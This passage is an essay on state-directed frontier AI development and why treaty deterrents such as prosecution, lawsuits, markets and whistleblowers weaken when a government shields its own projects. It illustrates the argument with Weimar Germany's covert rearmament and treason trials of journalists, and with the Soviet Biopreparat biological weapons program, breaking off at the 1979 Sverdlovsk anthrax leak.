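# State-directed AI development and the loss of corporate deterrents under a treaty

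## What deters a private AI developer, and what a state can remove

State-directed AI development is AI work that a government carries out, owns, orders or knowingly shelters. It is hard to fit into proposals to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work that produces them). Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek build most of these systems. A company's managers can go to prison, its customers can leave, and any of its employees can go to the authorities or the press. A treaty limiting AI development could use these risks to deter companies. No such treaty is in force, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance toward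 AI much smarter than humans.

A government that signs a treaty also appoints prosecutors, issues licenses and decides what counts as a state secret. If its own AI project violates the treaty, it has little reason to use these powers against that project. Some consequences would remain, since other countries can still watch, complain and retaliate. How much deterrence disappears depends on who applies each deterrent and what they need from the state to do so.

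### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty creates duties for states, and a company usually has no duty under it until its state passes a law to implement it. International human rights law works the same way. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states owe the obligations under it, and private developers have no duty under it to take precautions against AI as an existential threat. Some lawyers would like companies to owe such duties directly, but this is not yet international law.

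The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans an entire class of weapons and has 193 parties, shows how a treaty's ban reaches private firms through national law. Each party accepts the ban for itself, and Article VII obliges it to impose the same ban on the people and companies under its jurisdiction. The preparatory staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, wrote model legislation that begins "No person shall" and then repeats the treaty's list of forbidden acts almost word for word. OPCW guidance describes penal laws that apply to legal persons such as companies as well as to individuals, with criminal or administrative sanctions. Each party also sets up a National Authority to run the system at home, and police and prosecutors deal with offenders.

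Almost three decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, some parties still lack the national laws needed to implement it fully. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported implementing laws by July 2025, but only 130 had laws covering the full minimum set, which includes prohibitions, penalties and jurisdiction over offenses abroad. The other 27 had passed no law or had not reported one. These figures rely on the parties' own reports and don't show whether the laws are enforced.

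The United States passed its law in 1998. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter makes it a crime for any person to knowingly develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon. Violators face a fine or any term of years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the offense kills somebody. The Attorney General can also sue for up to $100,000 per violation, on a lower standard of proof, and the President can revoke a violator's right to export. A narrow exemption lets federal agencies, and anyone the proper officer authorizes, hold and transfer chemical weapons awaiting destruction, but it doesn't permit anyone to make or use new ones. If a federal agency did make new ones, enforcement would fall to the Attorney General, a member of the same administration.

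An AI treaty would need the same chain, but the drafting so far includes little detail on punishment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the 2025 draft requires each party only to prohibit and prevent restricted research. The draft leaves the penalties open, though Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that punish violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking, but they analyze only the technical mechanisms.

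### Who operates the corporate deterrents

Corporate deterrents are the consequences that discourage a company from breaking treaty rules. Different people operate them.

| Deterrent | Who operates it | What the company or its people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Public prosecutors and criminal courts | Liberty for individuals, fines for the firm |
| Civil penalties | An attorney general or a regulator | Money |
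| Withdrawal of licenses | Licensing and export-control agencies | The right to train, sell or export |
| Lawsuits | Injured people, shareholders, other private plaintiffs | Damages, and the privacy of internal documents |
| Market reaction | Customers, lenders, investors, recruits | Revenue, capital and staff |
| Exposure | Employees, and whoever receives their reports | Secrecy |

Governments directly control prosecution, civil penalties and licensing. Private people apply the other deterrents, but they still depend on the state. A plaintiff needs a court that will hear the case, and an employee who wants to disclose a secret needs a safe way to do so.

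California law already imposes modest deterrents on private AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Steptoe also warns of lost public goodwill and lawsuits by employees who suffer retaliation for reporting. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the publicity probably deters more than the fine.

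Insiders are people who know a program directly because they work in it or oversee it. An insider who reports a violation to an authority, a foreign body or the public is a whistleblower. Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project, meaning a prohibited program that one party hides from the others, and suggests offering them anonymous channels, asylum for their families, and money. The payments would be modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This model is harder to apply to state programs because the rewards come from fines, and a government that never fines itself would have no fines to share.

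### The condition for deterrence

A rational violator compares what it stands to gain with what it can expect to lose. The violation does not pay when

p × L > G

Here p is the probability that someone detects the violation early enough, and with good enough evidence, to act on it. L is the penalty, meaning everything the violator loses upon detection, including whatever the violation produced if the punisher takes it away. G is how much more the violator gains by violating than by complying. If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter the violation.

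Detection doesn't always lead to punishment, so the left-hand side of the formula is more accurately p × q × L, where q is the probability that a detected violation is punished. Prosecutors who are independent of the company keep q well above zero, while a legal shield lowers it. A legal shield is any rule or official act that protects a violator from punishment, such as statutory immunity, a pardon, state secrecy or a decision not to prosecute. A complete shield reduces q to zero, so domestic penalties have no deterrent effect, however good the detection.

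According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verification regime is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is, since a rational violator will pick the route where discovery is least likely. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that route to be hidden computing facilities as violations come to require less computing. Small facilities look like ordinary buildings and have few employees who might become whistleblowers.

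States can use the same formula, with different things in the slots. A company's gain is mostly money and market position. A state that breaks an AI agreement first gains a better chance of winning the race, and on the reasoning of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) the most stable agreement is the one that improves the first defector's chances least. The penalty changes as well. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause, and assigns each a payoff C for continued cooperation, T for a secret advance that succeeds, and R for the open race that follows if the rival finds out in time and restarts its own development. Cheating does not pay when

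p × (T − R) ≥ T − C

which is the basic condition again. The gain is T − C. The penalty, T − R, is the advantage that disappears when the rival starts running too, and no prosecutor or court has any part in it.

Gan finds that deterrence can work even when detection is far from certain (about 32 percent suffices in one illustrative example), but it requires a credible threat to respond. If the rival would rather keep waiting than restart a dangerous race, its threat isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters. This is the case at the start of the pause when Gan uses the high catastrophe risks of the scenario behind the model. It is the interstate equivalent of q falling to zero. So a state escapes domestic punishment by shielding itself, and it can escape foreign punishment if the other side is unwilling to respond.

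### Four ways for a state to direct development

Scher distinguishes covert state projects, which are good at security and may have secret data centers, from established companies, which are very good at AI and generally obey the law. Several arrangements fall between these two and mix public power with private organization.

A military program is the extreme case, in which nearly every corporate deterrent fails because the people who would enforce it work for the violator or need its permission. The armed forces or an intelligence agency build the system themselves with treasury money, and they have no customers or license to lose. Prosecution would require one part of the government to charge another for following orders. A private plaintiff would face the state's immunity in its own courts or official secrecy, and an insider who speaks out may be committing a crime.

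Lawmakers can choose to keep some of this deterrence for state projects. According to a section heading in Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* law, official capacity and superior orders are no defense, so on paper a Botswanan officer is as exposed to prosecution as a chemist in a private factory. Scher proposes a similar approach for AI, in which leaders would publicly declare that joining a covert project is a serious offense even on a superior's orders. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. California's legislators, by contrast, excluded lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. A legislative analysis from the California Legislature attributes this exemption to an amendment. It covers only lawful activity, but a federal program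 with proper federal authorization would presumably qualify.

A state-owned enterprise has more to lose because it keeps accounts, sells things, often abroad, and may have foreign lenders or minority shareholders. Foreign customers can still leave, and foreign governments can still cut off its supply of chips. Domestic penalties, however, become weaker. A fine moves money from one public account to another, and ministers can promise to protect the managers they appoint. Withdrawing the firm's license would destroy the state's own investment. A government might do that over corruption, but it is unlikely to do so over a violation it wanted.

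The third arrangement is the nationalized lab, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its AI work. This removes market pressure almost at once, because investors have sold or lost their shares and commercial customers may have no product left to refuse. Staff can also be bound by secrecy rules in their new state jobs. But outsiders know more about a recently private lab than about a purpose-built military program, including where its data centers are and who its leading researchers were. Those researchers chose to work for a private company and can often find work elsewhere, and a wave of resignations would be hard to hide. For at least a few years, the threat of exposure probably weakens less than the threat of prosecution.

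A compelled company stays in private hands but acts for the state because a law or a threat makes it do so. It keeps its shareholders, foreign assets and customers, so the market can still punish it if its conduct becomes known. But it no longer faces domestic penalties, since the government can hardly prosecute a firm for obeying it, and it may be protected from lawsuits too. American telephone companies, for example, faced dozens of lawsuits for helping the government with warrantless surveillance. In 2008 Congress passed an immunity statute under which courts dismissed these cases once the Attorney General had certified that the government had asked for the help. A government can also gain this kind of control gradually, through contracts, orders, licenses or shareholdings that stop short of full ownership, a process known as soft nationalization.

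### The company nobody prosecutes

A government can disable deterrents even without owning the developer, giving it orders or signing a contract with it. If a privately owned developer runs a prohibited training program on its own initiative, and its government learns of this but opens no investigation, q is zero for every penalty that a public official would have to impose. Investors may even be pleased if they expect the government to stay silent.

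If the government knows about the work and stays silent to protect it, that already counts as state-directed development. But outsiders can't easily tell such protection from a short-staffed prosecutor's office or honest doubt about the evidence. Scher sees the risk of lax self-policing and suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Existing whistleblower law lacks this international reach. The California act protects employees who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or people with the relevant responsibilities inside the company, but not those who report to a foreign government or treaty body. If state and federal officials both ignore a report, the employee has no other protected outside channel under that act.

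Private ownership, then, guarantees that a government could enforce against somebody other than itself. It does not guarantee that it will.

### When a company's act becomes the state's act

Other parties to a treaty will want to hold somebody responsible, which requires attribution, the legal test of whether an act by a person or company counts as an act of the state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the standard rules in its articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001.

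Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, armies and local authorities. Whatever they do in their official capacity is an act of the state, regardless of their rank. If a military cyber command trains a model above the treaty's limit, the state has trained it. Under Article 7 this holds even if the command disobeyed its instructions, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a rogue general.

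Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Suppose a statute authorizes a private AI company to approve other firms' training runs, and the company approves one that the treaty forbids. That approval is an act of the state, but the company's sale of a chatbot is not. Similarly, a railway with police powers acts for the state when it makes an arrest but not when it sells a ticket.

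Article 8 treats private conduct as an act of the state if the state instructs, directs or controls it. Any one of the three is enough, so a ministry that orders a lab to continue a banned training run makes that run an act of the state. In its 1986 judgment on American backing for the contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that general support was not enough and required effective control over the specific operations in question. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) recounts that financing and equipping a group, picking its targets and planning an operation as a whole did not meet this test. An appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied a looser standard of overall control in 1999, but the International Court kept to its stricter one in 2007. Under that stricter standard, subsidized chips and a large defense contract would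 not turn a lab's secret training run into an act of the state.

State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state, because international law generally treats a corporation as separate from its owner. The conduct is attributable if the state used its ownership to bring about the particular result. It can therefore be easier to attribute the conduct of a private company compelled by a written order than that of a state-owned enterprise whose managers understood what the government wanted without an order.

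A state that declines to prosecute a company is usually responsible only for its own omission, not for the company's act. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible first for failing to protect the embassy, and then for the occupation itself once Iran's leaders had endorsed it. Under an AI treaty that obliged parties to prevent prohibited development, a company's project would likewise be evidence that the government had failed in its duty. If the government publicly approved the project, it could become responsible for the project itself.

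A domestic legal shield does not excuse a state's breach of international law. But the consequences differ from those that deter a company. The responsible state must stop the breach and make reparation, and injured states may take countermeasures, such as suspending obligations they owe it, but nobody goes to prison. Attribution raises the penalty for a violation that others have already discovered, but it does not make discovery more likely. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a state can meet every evidentiary requirement of attribution internally while disclosing nothing to its legislature or public.

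### Why foreign courts are a poor substitute

Prosecutors abroad might act if those at home will not. The chemical weapons chapter of the US criminal code covers acts abroad by or against US nationals, so a foreign weapons maker could in principle face charges in the United States. An AI treaty could call for its parties to pass laws with similar reach, but immunity would be an obstacle to prosecution.

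States are legal equals, and the courts of one do not judge the sovereign acts of another. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing civil claims over Nazi-era crimes, and that the gravity of the crimes did not remove that immunity. Many countries make an exception for commercial activity, so a state-owned enterprise that sells AI services abroad has weaker protection than an army laboratory. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the American statute on foreign state immunity does not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-controlled bank, from criminal prosecution, but it sent the bank's remaining immunity arguments back to a lower court.

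Officials have their own immunity from foreign criminal courts. For serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, it covers everything they do. The International Court of Justice found in 2002 that Belgium had broken this rule just by issuing an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister. Lower officials are immune only for official acts, but that immunity continues after they leave office. A colonel who runs a prohibited training cluster on orders is performing an official act. Courts have set this immunity aside for a few grave crimes. In 1999, Britain's highest court allowed extradition proceedings for torture to go ahead against Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. Several of the judges relied on the fact that the torture convention defines the crime as one that involves public officials. An AI treaty could define its crimes in the same way or expressly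 waive immunity. If it did neither, the main risk to the colonel would be foreign sanctions.

Private companies get much less immunity in foreign courts than states do. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, argued in an American court that it was immune because it had acted for foreign governments, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2021. An AI company compelled by its government would have reason to worry about that precedent if it had offices or money abroad, even if the government had promised it complete protection.

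Whether a developer is privately or state owned therefore makes a clear difference in foreign courts and some difference in the market. It may make very little difference at home, because a government can protect a private firm as fully as its own military, and could also choose to punish its own officers. Deterrence at home may depend more on the government's willingness to enforce the law than on who owns the developer.

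## Germany's secret rearmament and the treason trials, 1919–1935

Private companies did much of the work when Germany evaded the arms limits of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement it signed in June 1919 after losing the First World War. These companies had owners, creditors and foreign customers, and by the late 1920s German law forbade much of what the treaty forbade. Even so, German prosecutors are not known to have charged Junkers, Krupp or the shipyards with breaking the limits, though they did charge journalists who wrote about the violations.

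### The limits and the laws behind them

The Treaty of Versailles capped the German army at 100,000 men, abolished conscription, and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. Only factories that the Allies had approved could make weapons. Allied officers from the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission inspected barracks and factories inside Germany. The army, known as the Reichswehr, violated the limits from the outset. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919), it hid existing weapons and armed and trained an illegal paramilitary force, the "black Reichswehr".

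Germany had laws implementing the treaty. Parliament made the treaty part of German law on 16 July 1919, and the Reichsgericht, the country's supreme court, acknowledged in *Landesverratsvorschriften und Vertrag von Versailles* (1929) that the treaty overrode even the constitution where they conflicted. Two ordinances of July 1926 made it a crime to build aircraft for military purposes or to give forbidden military flight training, punishable by a fine or up to three months in prison. A litigant cited these ordinances in BGH (1992), a case before the Federal Court of Justice. The *Gesetz über Kriegsgerät* (1927), or War Material Act, then banned the import and export of war material and, with some exceptions, its manufacture, storage and sale at home. It passed with a majority large enough to amend the constitution, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Kriegsgerät*, an index entry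 for the parliamentary debates.

The inspectors left on 31 January 1927, six months before that act passed, although their commission had found violations. The Evening Star's *Germany's Rifle Stores* (1925) lists some of them: the army was illegally taking in young volunteers for about two months at a time, about thirty military establishments that Germany had been told to close were in use again, and factories were making arms without permission. After the commission left, the Council of the League of Nations could still order investigations under Article 213 of the treaty, but it never did.

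### What the companies did and what they got for it

The Allies barred Germany from building any aircraft until May 1922, and for four years afterward they restricted the size and performance of civil ones. This hurt the business of Hugo Junkers, an aircraft manufacturer in Dessau. In 1922 he agreed to build military aircraft at Fili, near Moscow. The Reichswehr initiated the deal because it wanted an aircraft industry beyond the reach of Allied inspectors. Its commander, Hans von Seeckt, had set up a secret office, Special Group R, to arrange arms production in Soviet Russia. This office promised Junkers starting capital, and the Soviet government provided a factory and promised orders for its air force. But Soviet orders fell short, the money ran out, and by 1925 the firm was close to collapse. The German government, a major creditor, temporarily took control of the aircraft company.

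Krupp, the Essen steelmaker that had supplied much of the old imperial army's artillery, needed less government help. It owned gun patents that it could hardly use at home, and from about 1920 it traded patents and licenses for shares in Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, until it held roughly a third of the company. Krupp engineers moved to Sweden and continued designing guns, which led to the 88-millimeter anti-aircraft gun of the Second World War. In 1922 Krupp also agreed to develop weapons jointly with the defense ministry, which gave the army a claim on the results. The arrangement cost the government little at first, because Krupp had acquired its Swedish stake with patents and could expect to profit from Bofors's lawful exports.

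In 1922 German shipyards, among them Krupp's Germania yard in Kiel, founded a submarine design office in The Hague called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), whose Dutch registration concealed its German owners. The navy backed the office and later subsidized it from secret funds run by Captain Walter Lohmann, who controlled millions of marks that parliament had never approved for such uses. IvS sold its designs to Turkey, Finland and other countries. Foreign yards built the boats, and German crews tested some of them. The navy got working prototypes partly at other countries' expense, while the shipyards earned fees and kept their design teams together.

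Prosecutors had an obvious reason to leave these firms alone. A trial of Junkers would have put Special Group R's contracts into evidence, and the firm's obvious defense would have been that the army had asked for the aircraft. Later prosecutions and threats of prosecution did little to enforce the treaty. In 1933 the Nazi government threatened to prosecute Hugo Junkers for treason, forcing him to surrender his patents and a majority of his shares. After the Second World War, American prosecutors used Krupp's secret work as evidence that the firm's leaders had planned aggressive war. The judges dismissed that charge in 1948 and convicted most of the defendants of other crimes, chiefly the use of slave labor.

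Private ownership did not deter these companies from violating the treaty once the government wanted them to. The laws of 1926 and 1927 hardly mattered because the chance of punishment at home was close to zero. State money also reduced what the companies stood to lose in the market. Junkers nearly went bankrupt because Soviet orders and German subsidies fell short of what he expected, not because customers objected to a treaty violation.

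### Exposures that succeeded, and the Allies' response

Private ownership did matter in one respect, since a private company could fall out with its sponsor. Junkers believed the army had broken its promises, and in 1926 his firm set out its claims in a memorandum that reached members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On 3 December the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the Junkers factory in Russia and on shells the Reichswehr had bought from the Soviets and shipped to the German port of Stettin. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, told the Reichstag about the Russian ventures, the secret money behind them and the army's ties to right-wing paramilitary groups. Nationalist deputies called him a traitor and walked out. The next day the government of Wilhelm Marx lost a confidence vote.

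Scheidemann and the *Guardian* both had legal protection that an ordinary German journalist lacked. The German constitution protected deputies from prosecution for what they said in parliament, and it also protected anyone who reported their words accurately. The *Guardian*'s editors worked under British law.

The exposures brought down a cabinet but did not end the rearmament. Marx returned in January 1927 with a more right-wing coalition and the same defense minister, Otto Gessler. According to Tscheu's *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (2026), that cabinet began to turn the army's illegal program into a state-run one, and the next cabinet, led by a Social Democrat, continued it. A second scandal broke in August 1927, when a Berlin newspaper revealed that Lohmann had put secret navy money into a failing film company. The navy retired him, Gessler resigned, and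 ministers supervised the secret projects more closely but did not end them.

On 12 December 1926, nine days after the first *Guardian* report, the Allies agreed in Geneva to withdraw the control commission, and they did not reverse the decision after Scheidemann's speech. One reason is that they learned little from the exposures. Tscheu writes that by the mid-1920s Allied governments knew about most of the illegal rearmament and tolerated it to an extent.

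The Allies also remembered the problems that enforcement had recently caused. In January 1923 France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The occupation was expensive, divided France from Britain and gave German nationalists a cause. In June 1925 the Allies took a milder approach. They accused Germany of failing to disarm and delayed their own withdrawal from the Cologne area. But that October Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno Treaties. British and French leaders wanted to protect this settlement, and pressing the disarmament complaints would have weakened Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister on whom it depended.

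German diplomats worried more about foreign voters than about foreign governments. In 1926 the German envoy in Brussels reported that experienced party leaders paid less attention to attacks on the Reichswehr in the German press, but that the repeated stories did affect the general public. Publicity could therefore make violations riskier for Germany by making them awkward for democratic governments to tolerate, but not enough to deter Germany in this case. Gan's condition for a credible response applies here almost exactly, because the other parties had good evidence and preferred not to act on it.

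In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and was restoring conscription. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build submarines up to 45 percent of Britain's submarine tonnage. Germany launched its first new submarine that month, based on an IvS design that a Finnish yard had already built.

### The people who went on trial

Tscheu reports that the supreme court convicted journalists of treason over their publications in only eleven cases, most of which involved writers with communist ties. Critics at the time believed that German courts were convicting hundreds of people for treason each year. Many other investigations of journalists ended early, often because the Foreign Office wanted them to. Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief prosecutor until the end of 1926, said in 1922 that prosecuting somebody for revealing a hidden arms depot could do more harm than the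 article, since it suggested that the government had something to hide. Convicted journalists usually served their time in a fortress, a mild form of detention, and could keep writing there. Parliament also passed frequent amnesties. Berthold Jacob, who went on trial in 1928, had said beforehand that he and his supporters were unconcerned about prosecution.

Insiders risked much more. Walter Bullerjahn, an employee at an industrial works in the Berlin suburb of Wittenau, received fifteen years of penal servitude in December 1925. The Hawera Star's *High Treason* (1925) reported the court's finding that he had sold information to the Allied commission, which then inspected the works. The court sat in secret and relied on an unnamed witness. In 1928 it came out that the witness was a director of Bullerjahn's employer and that the evidence was hearsay. The company's management had thus helped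 the state punish a suspected whistleblower, who spent years in prison before the court acquitted him for lack of proof at a new trial in 1932.

Jacob and his editor, Fritz Küster, were tried for two 1925 articles in the pacifist newspaper *Das Andere Deutschland*. On 31 March that year, some eighty soldiers had drowned when a pontoon ferry sank during an army exercise at Veltheim on the Weser. Jacob wrote that many of the dead were temporary volunteers, whom the army was using to get around the 100,000-man limit. Ebermayer suspended the case to protect the Locarno negotiations, but his successor, Karl August Werner, revived it. In March 1928 the court found that the claims were false but that both men had believed them, and convicted them of attempted treason. They were sentenced to nine months in a fortress, but an amnesty spared them from serving the sentence. In June 1925 the Allies had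 made the use of such volunteers one of their central complaints, but the court did not think the newspaper had influenced them.

### How revealing a crime became treason

Section 92 of the criminal code punished anyone who published news while knowing that the "good of the Reich" required keeping it secret from another government. An 1884 ruling treated this good as a question of fact, and the court relied on government experts, especially from the Foreign Office, to assess it. Whether the secret activity was legal was irrelevant, so the government could break the treaty and then supply the experts who told the court why the breach had to stay secret.

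The defense replied that the treaty was German law, so the two men had merely pointed out a violation of German law, which could not be treason. The Reichsgericht accepted that the legal order was a single whole but still rejected the argument. It reasoned that no provision of the treaty repealed section 92, and that a state could no more give up the protection of its secrets than its right to self-defense. The constitution, it held, protected free speech only within the limits of general laws, including the criminal code. The court also held that the duty to keep treaties fell on the states that had signed them, not on their citizens. Citizens owed loyalty to their own country and could seek compliance with its laws only through its own authorities, "never through denunciation to foreign governments".

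The defense lawyers objected that the defense ministry never answered such complaints. Wilhelm Groener, Gessler's successor, confirmed that in the mid-1920s nobody could be sure where in the ministry to complain. The judges considered this irrelevant because neither defendant had tried to complain. A year later the court stated the doctrine more bluntly in a ruling titled *Spionagegesetz* (1931). It held that the treaty did not determine which secrets people had to keep for the country's defense, and that it created duties only between states, so no German gained a right to reveal breaches to a foreign government.

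The doctrine's weak point as a way to enforce any treaty is that it treats the domestic authorities as the proper place to report a violation even when they are the violator. If a state could ban frontier AI projects by law and still run a classified one of its own, it could use the same reasoning to punish an employee who disclosed that project to another party to the treaty.

### Ossietzky and the court that would not reopen the case

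The most famous trial concerned a true article about military flying units under civilian cover. Walter Kreiser wrote it, and Carl von Ossietzky published it on 12 March 1929 in *Die Weltbühne*, the weekly he edited. Kreiser wrote that a coastal flight department of the airline Lufthansa was really part of the navy, and that a unit at a Berlin airfield had changed its name to look like a test department of Albatros, an aircraft manufacturer. He added that each unit had thirty to forty aircraft and that not all of them were always in Germany.

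The trial took place behind closed doors in November 1931. The military expert confirmed under oath that both units were disguised military establishments, and the court treated this as proof that the defendants had betrayed real secrets. It sentenced each man to eighteen months in prison, six times the maximum the 1926 ordinance set for building a military aircraft. According to a defense lawyer's shorthand notes, the judges said the army command could have considered itself obliged to build an air force for national defense. They did not extend this emergency justification to the men who had exposed the violations.

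The Foreign Office had tried to stall the case and then wanted a conviction only for attempted treason, but it had lost influence since Stresemann's death in 1929. Its fears were reasonable. Tscheu recounts that shortly before a disarmament conference in Geneva, the *New York Evening Post* concluded that the court had in effect confirmed the charge against Germany. Kreiser fled to France and published reports on the secret trial. Ossietzky entered prison in May 1932 and left under an amnesty that December. The Nazis arrested him a few months later. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment by the Gestapo.

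Carl von Ossietzky's daughter, Rosalinde von Ossietzky-Palm, applied to reopen the case and have him acquitted. A Berlin court refused in July 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected her appeal in December 1992. German law allowed a court to reopen a conviction because of new facts or evidence, but not because the original judges had misapplied the law. The Federal Court of Justice therefore asked whether foreign governments had already known the exact details for which the men were convicted; general knowledge of German rearmament was not enough. Two historians testified for the family, but the French intelligence report on which they relied was dated six days after the article, and one of them learned that the underlying files were not accessible. The daughter also accused the judges of 1931 of deliberately perverting the law. The court ruled that she had raised this too late and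 added that the judges' view was not completely untenable by the standards of the time.

Ossietzky-Palm called the reasoning formalistic, and her supporters saw the decision as a second failure of German justice. It did not endorse the 1928 doctrine, but it left the conviction standing. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Wiederaufnahmerechts* (1993), a bill by Social Democratic members of the Bundestag, would have let courts reopen convictions for legal errors, but it did not become law.

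Tscheu (2024) points out in *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik* that the articles of the 1920s would no longer be crimes, because section 93 of today's German criminal code excludes from state secrets any breach of agreed arms limits that Germany is hiding from its treaty partners. But section 97a still punishes anyone who passes such an illegal secret to a foreign power and thereby creates a danger of serious harm to Germany's external security. A German who discovers a secret violation is therefore safer telling a newspaper than telling the government it was meant to deceive.

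## Biopreparat, the Soviet enterprise that made biological weapons

Germany's secret rearmament leaked because newspapers could report it, deputies could speak about it, and the aircraft maker Junkers could fall out with the army. There were few such ways for a secret to leak in the Soviet Union of the 1970s and 1980s, where the state owned the laboratories and the press. The state ran the largest biological weapons program in history, partly through Biopreparat, a state enterprise that officially made medicines and vaccines. The program violated a treaty for more than fourteen years before another government obtained credible evidence of its scale.

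### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons, and it requires each party to impose the ban at home. A country's laboratories may still grow dangerous germs, such as anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, as long as the kinds and quantities they hold have a protective or other peaceful justification.

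Nobody was responsible for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the original British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions. A party that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the late 1980s the parties began exchanging annual declarations, and the Soviet ones described a purely defensive program.

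The parties did not appoint experts to study verification until September 1991. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) identified 21 possible measures, but the United States rejected a later draft protocol in 2001. The convention still has no inspections, and Dando and Whitby (2025) think it is unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

### A drug maker under military command

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of an existing germ weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who had influence with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly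 said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Like the German arms makers, the scientists had their own reasons for wanting to do the prohibited work.

The government set up Biopreparat in 1973–74. Officially it belonged to the civilian microbiological industry, but it reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the weapons program. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, oversaw its plans. The commission's last five-year plan listed nearly 300 projects. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, describes the arrangement in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). He was an army colonel but never wore his uniform, and one of his two internal passports identified him as a civilian. The staff called the Ministry of Defense "the Customer".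 The state funded Biopreparat, so it had no outside lender or shareholder who could question its purpose.

Estimates of Biopreparat's size differ partly because they count different things. Biopreparat alone employed some 30,000 to 40,000 people. A book review, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, gives 65,000 for the entire program, which also included military institutes and parts of several ministries. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants with civilian cover. At least seven or eight of the plants, according to Leitenberg, were ready to start making weapons in wartime, and together they could have produced thousands of tons of germs.

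Few of these people officially knew the purpose of their work. Slides from CISSM (2013), a center for security studies at the University of Maryland, describe three levels of knowledge. The open cover story was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian. Some employees were told a second story, that the institute secretly studied defenses against biological attack, which the convention allowed. Only people with an "F" clearance were supposed to know about the weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that anyone but a child would have guessed that the work was for weapons.

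The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in each institute to guard documents and control communications. Its officers told scientists that the United States was secretly making biological weapons too, but never showed them any evidence. Biopreparat scientists have also said that nobody told them about the convention. The party newspaper, *Pravda*, reported that the convention had taken effect but left out the articles containing the ban. People can't report violations of a treaty they don't know about, which is a practical argument for Scher's proposal that leaders tell their own staff publicly that covert AI work is a serious offense.

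The ban made the secrecy stricter. Zilinskas explains that the program was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union could lawfully own nuclear weapons but could not admit to owning biological ones.

### From Sverdlovsk to Pasechnik

The first visible sign of the Soviet weapons program was an accident in early April 1979. Maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores escaped. At least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept foreign investigators out of the city.

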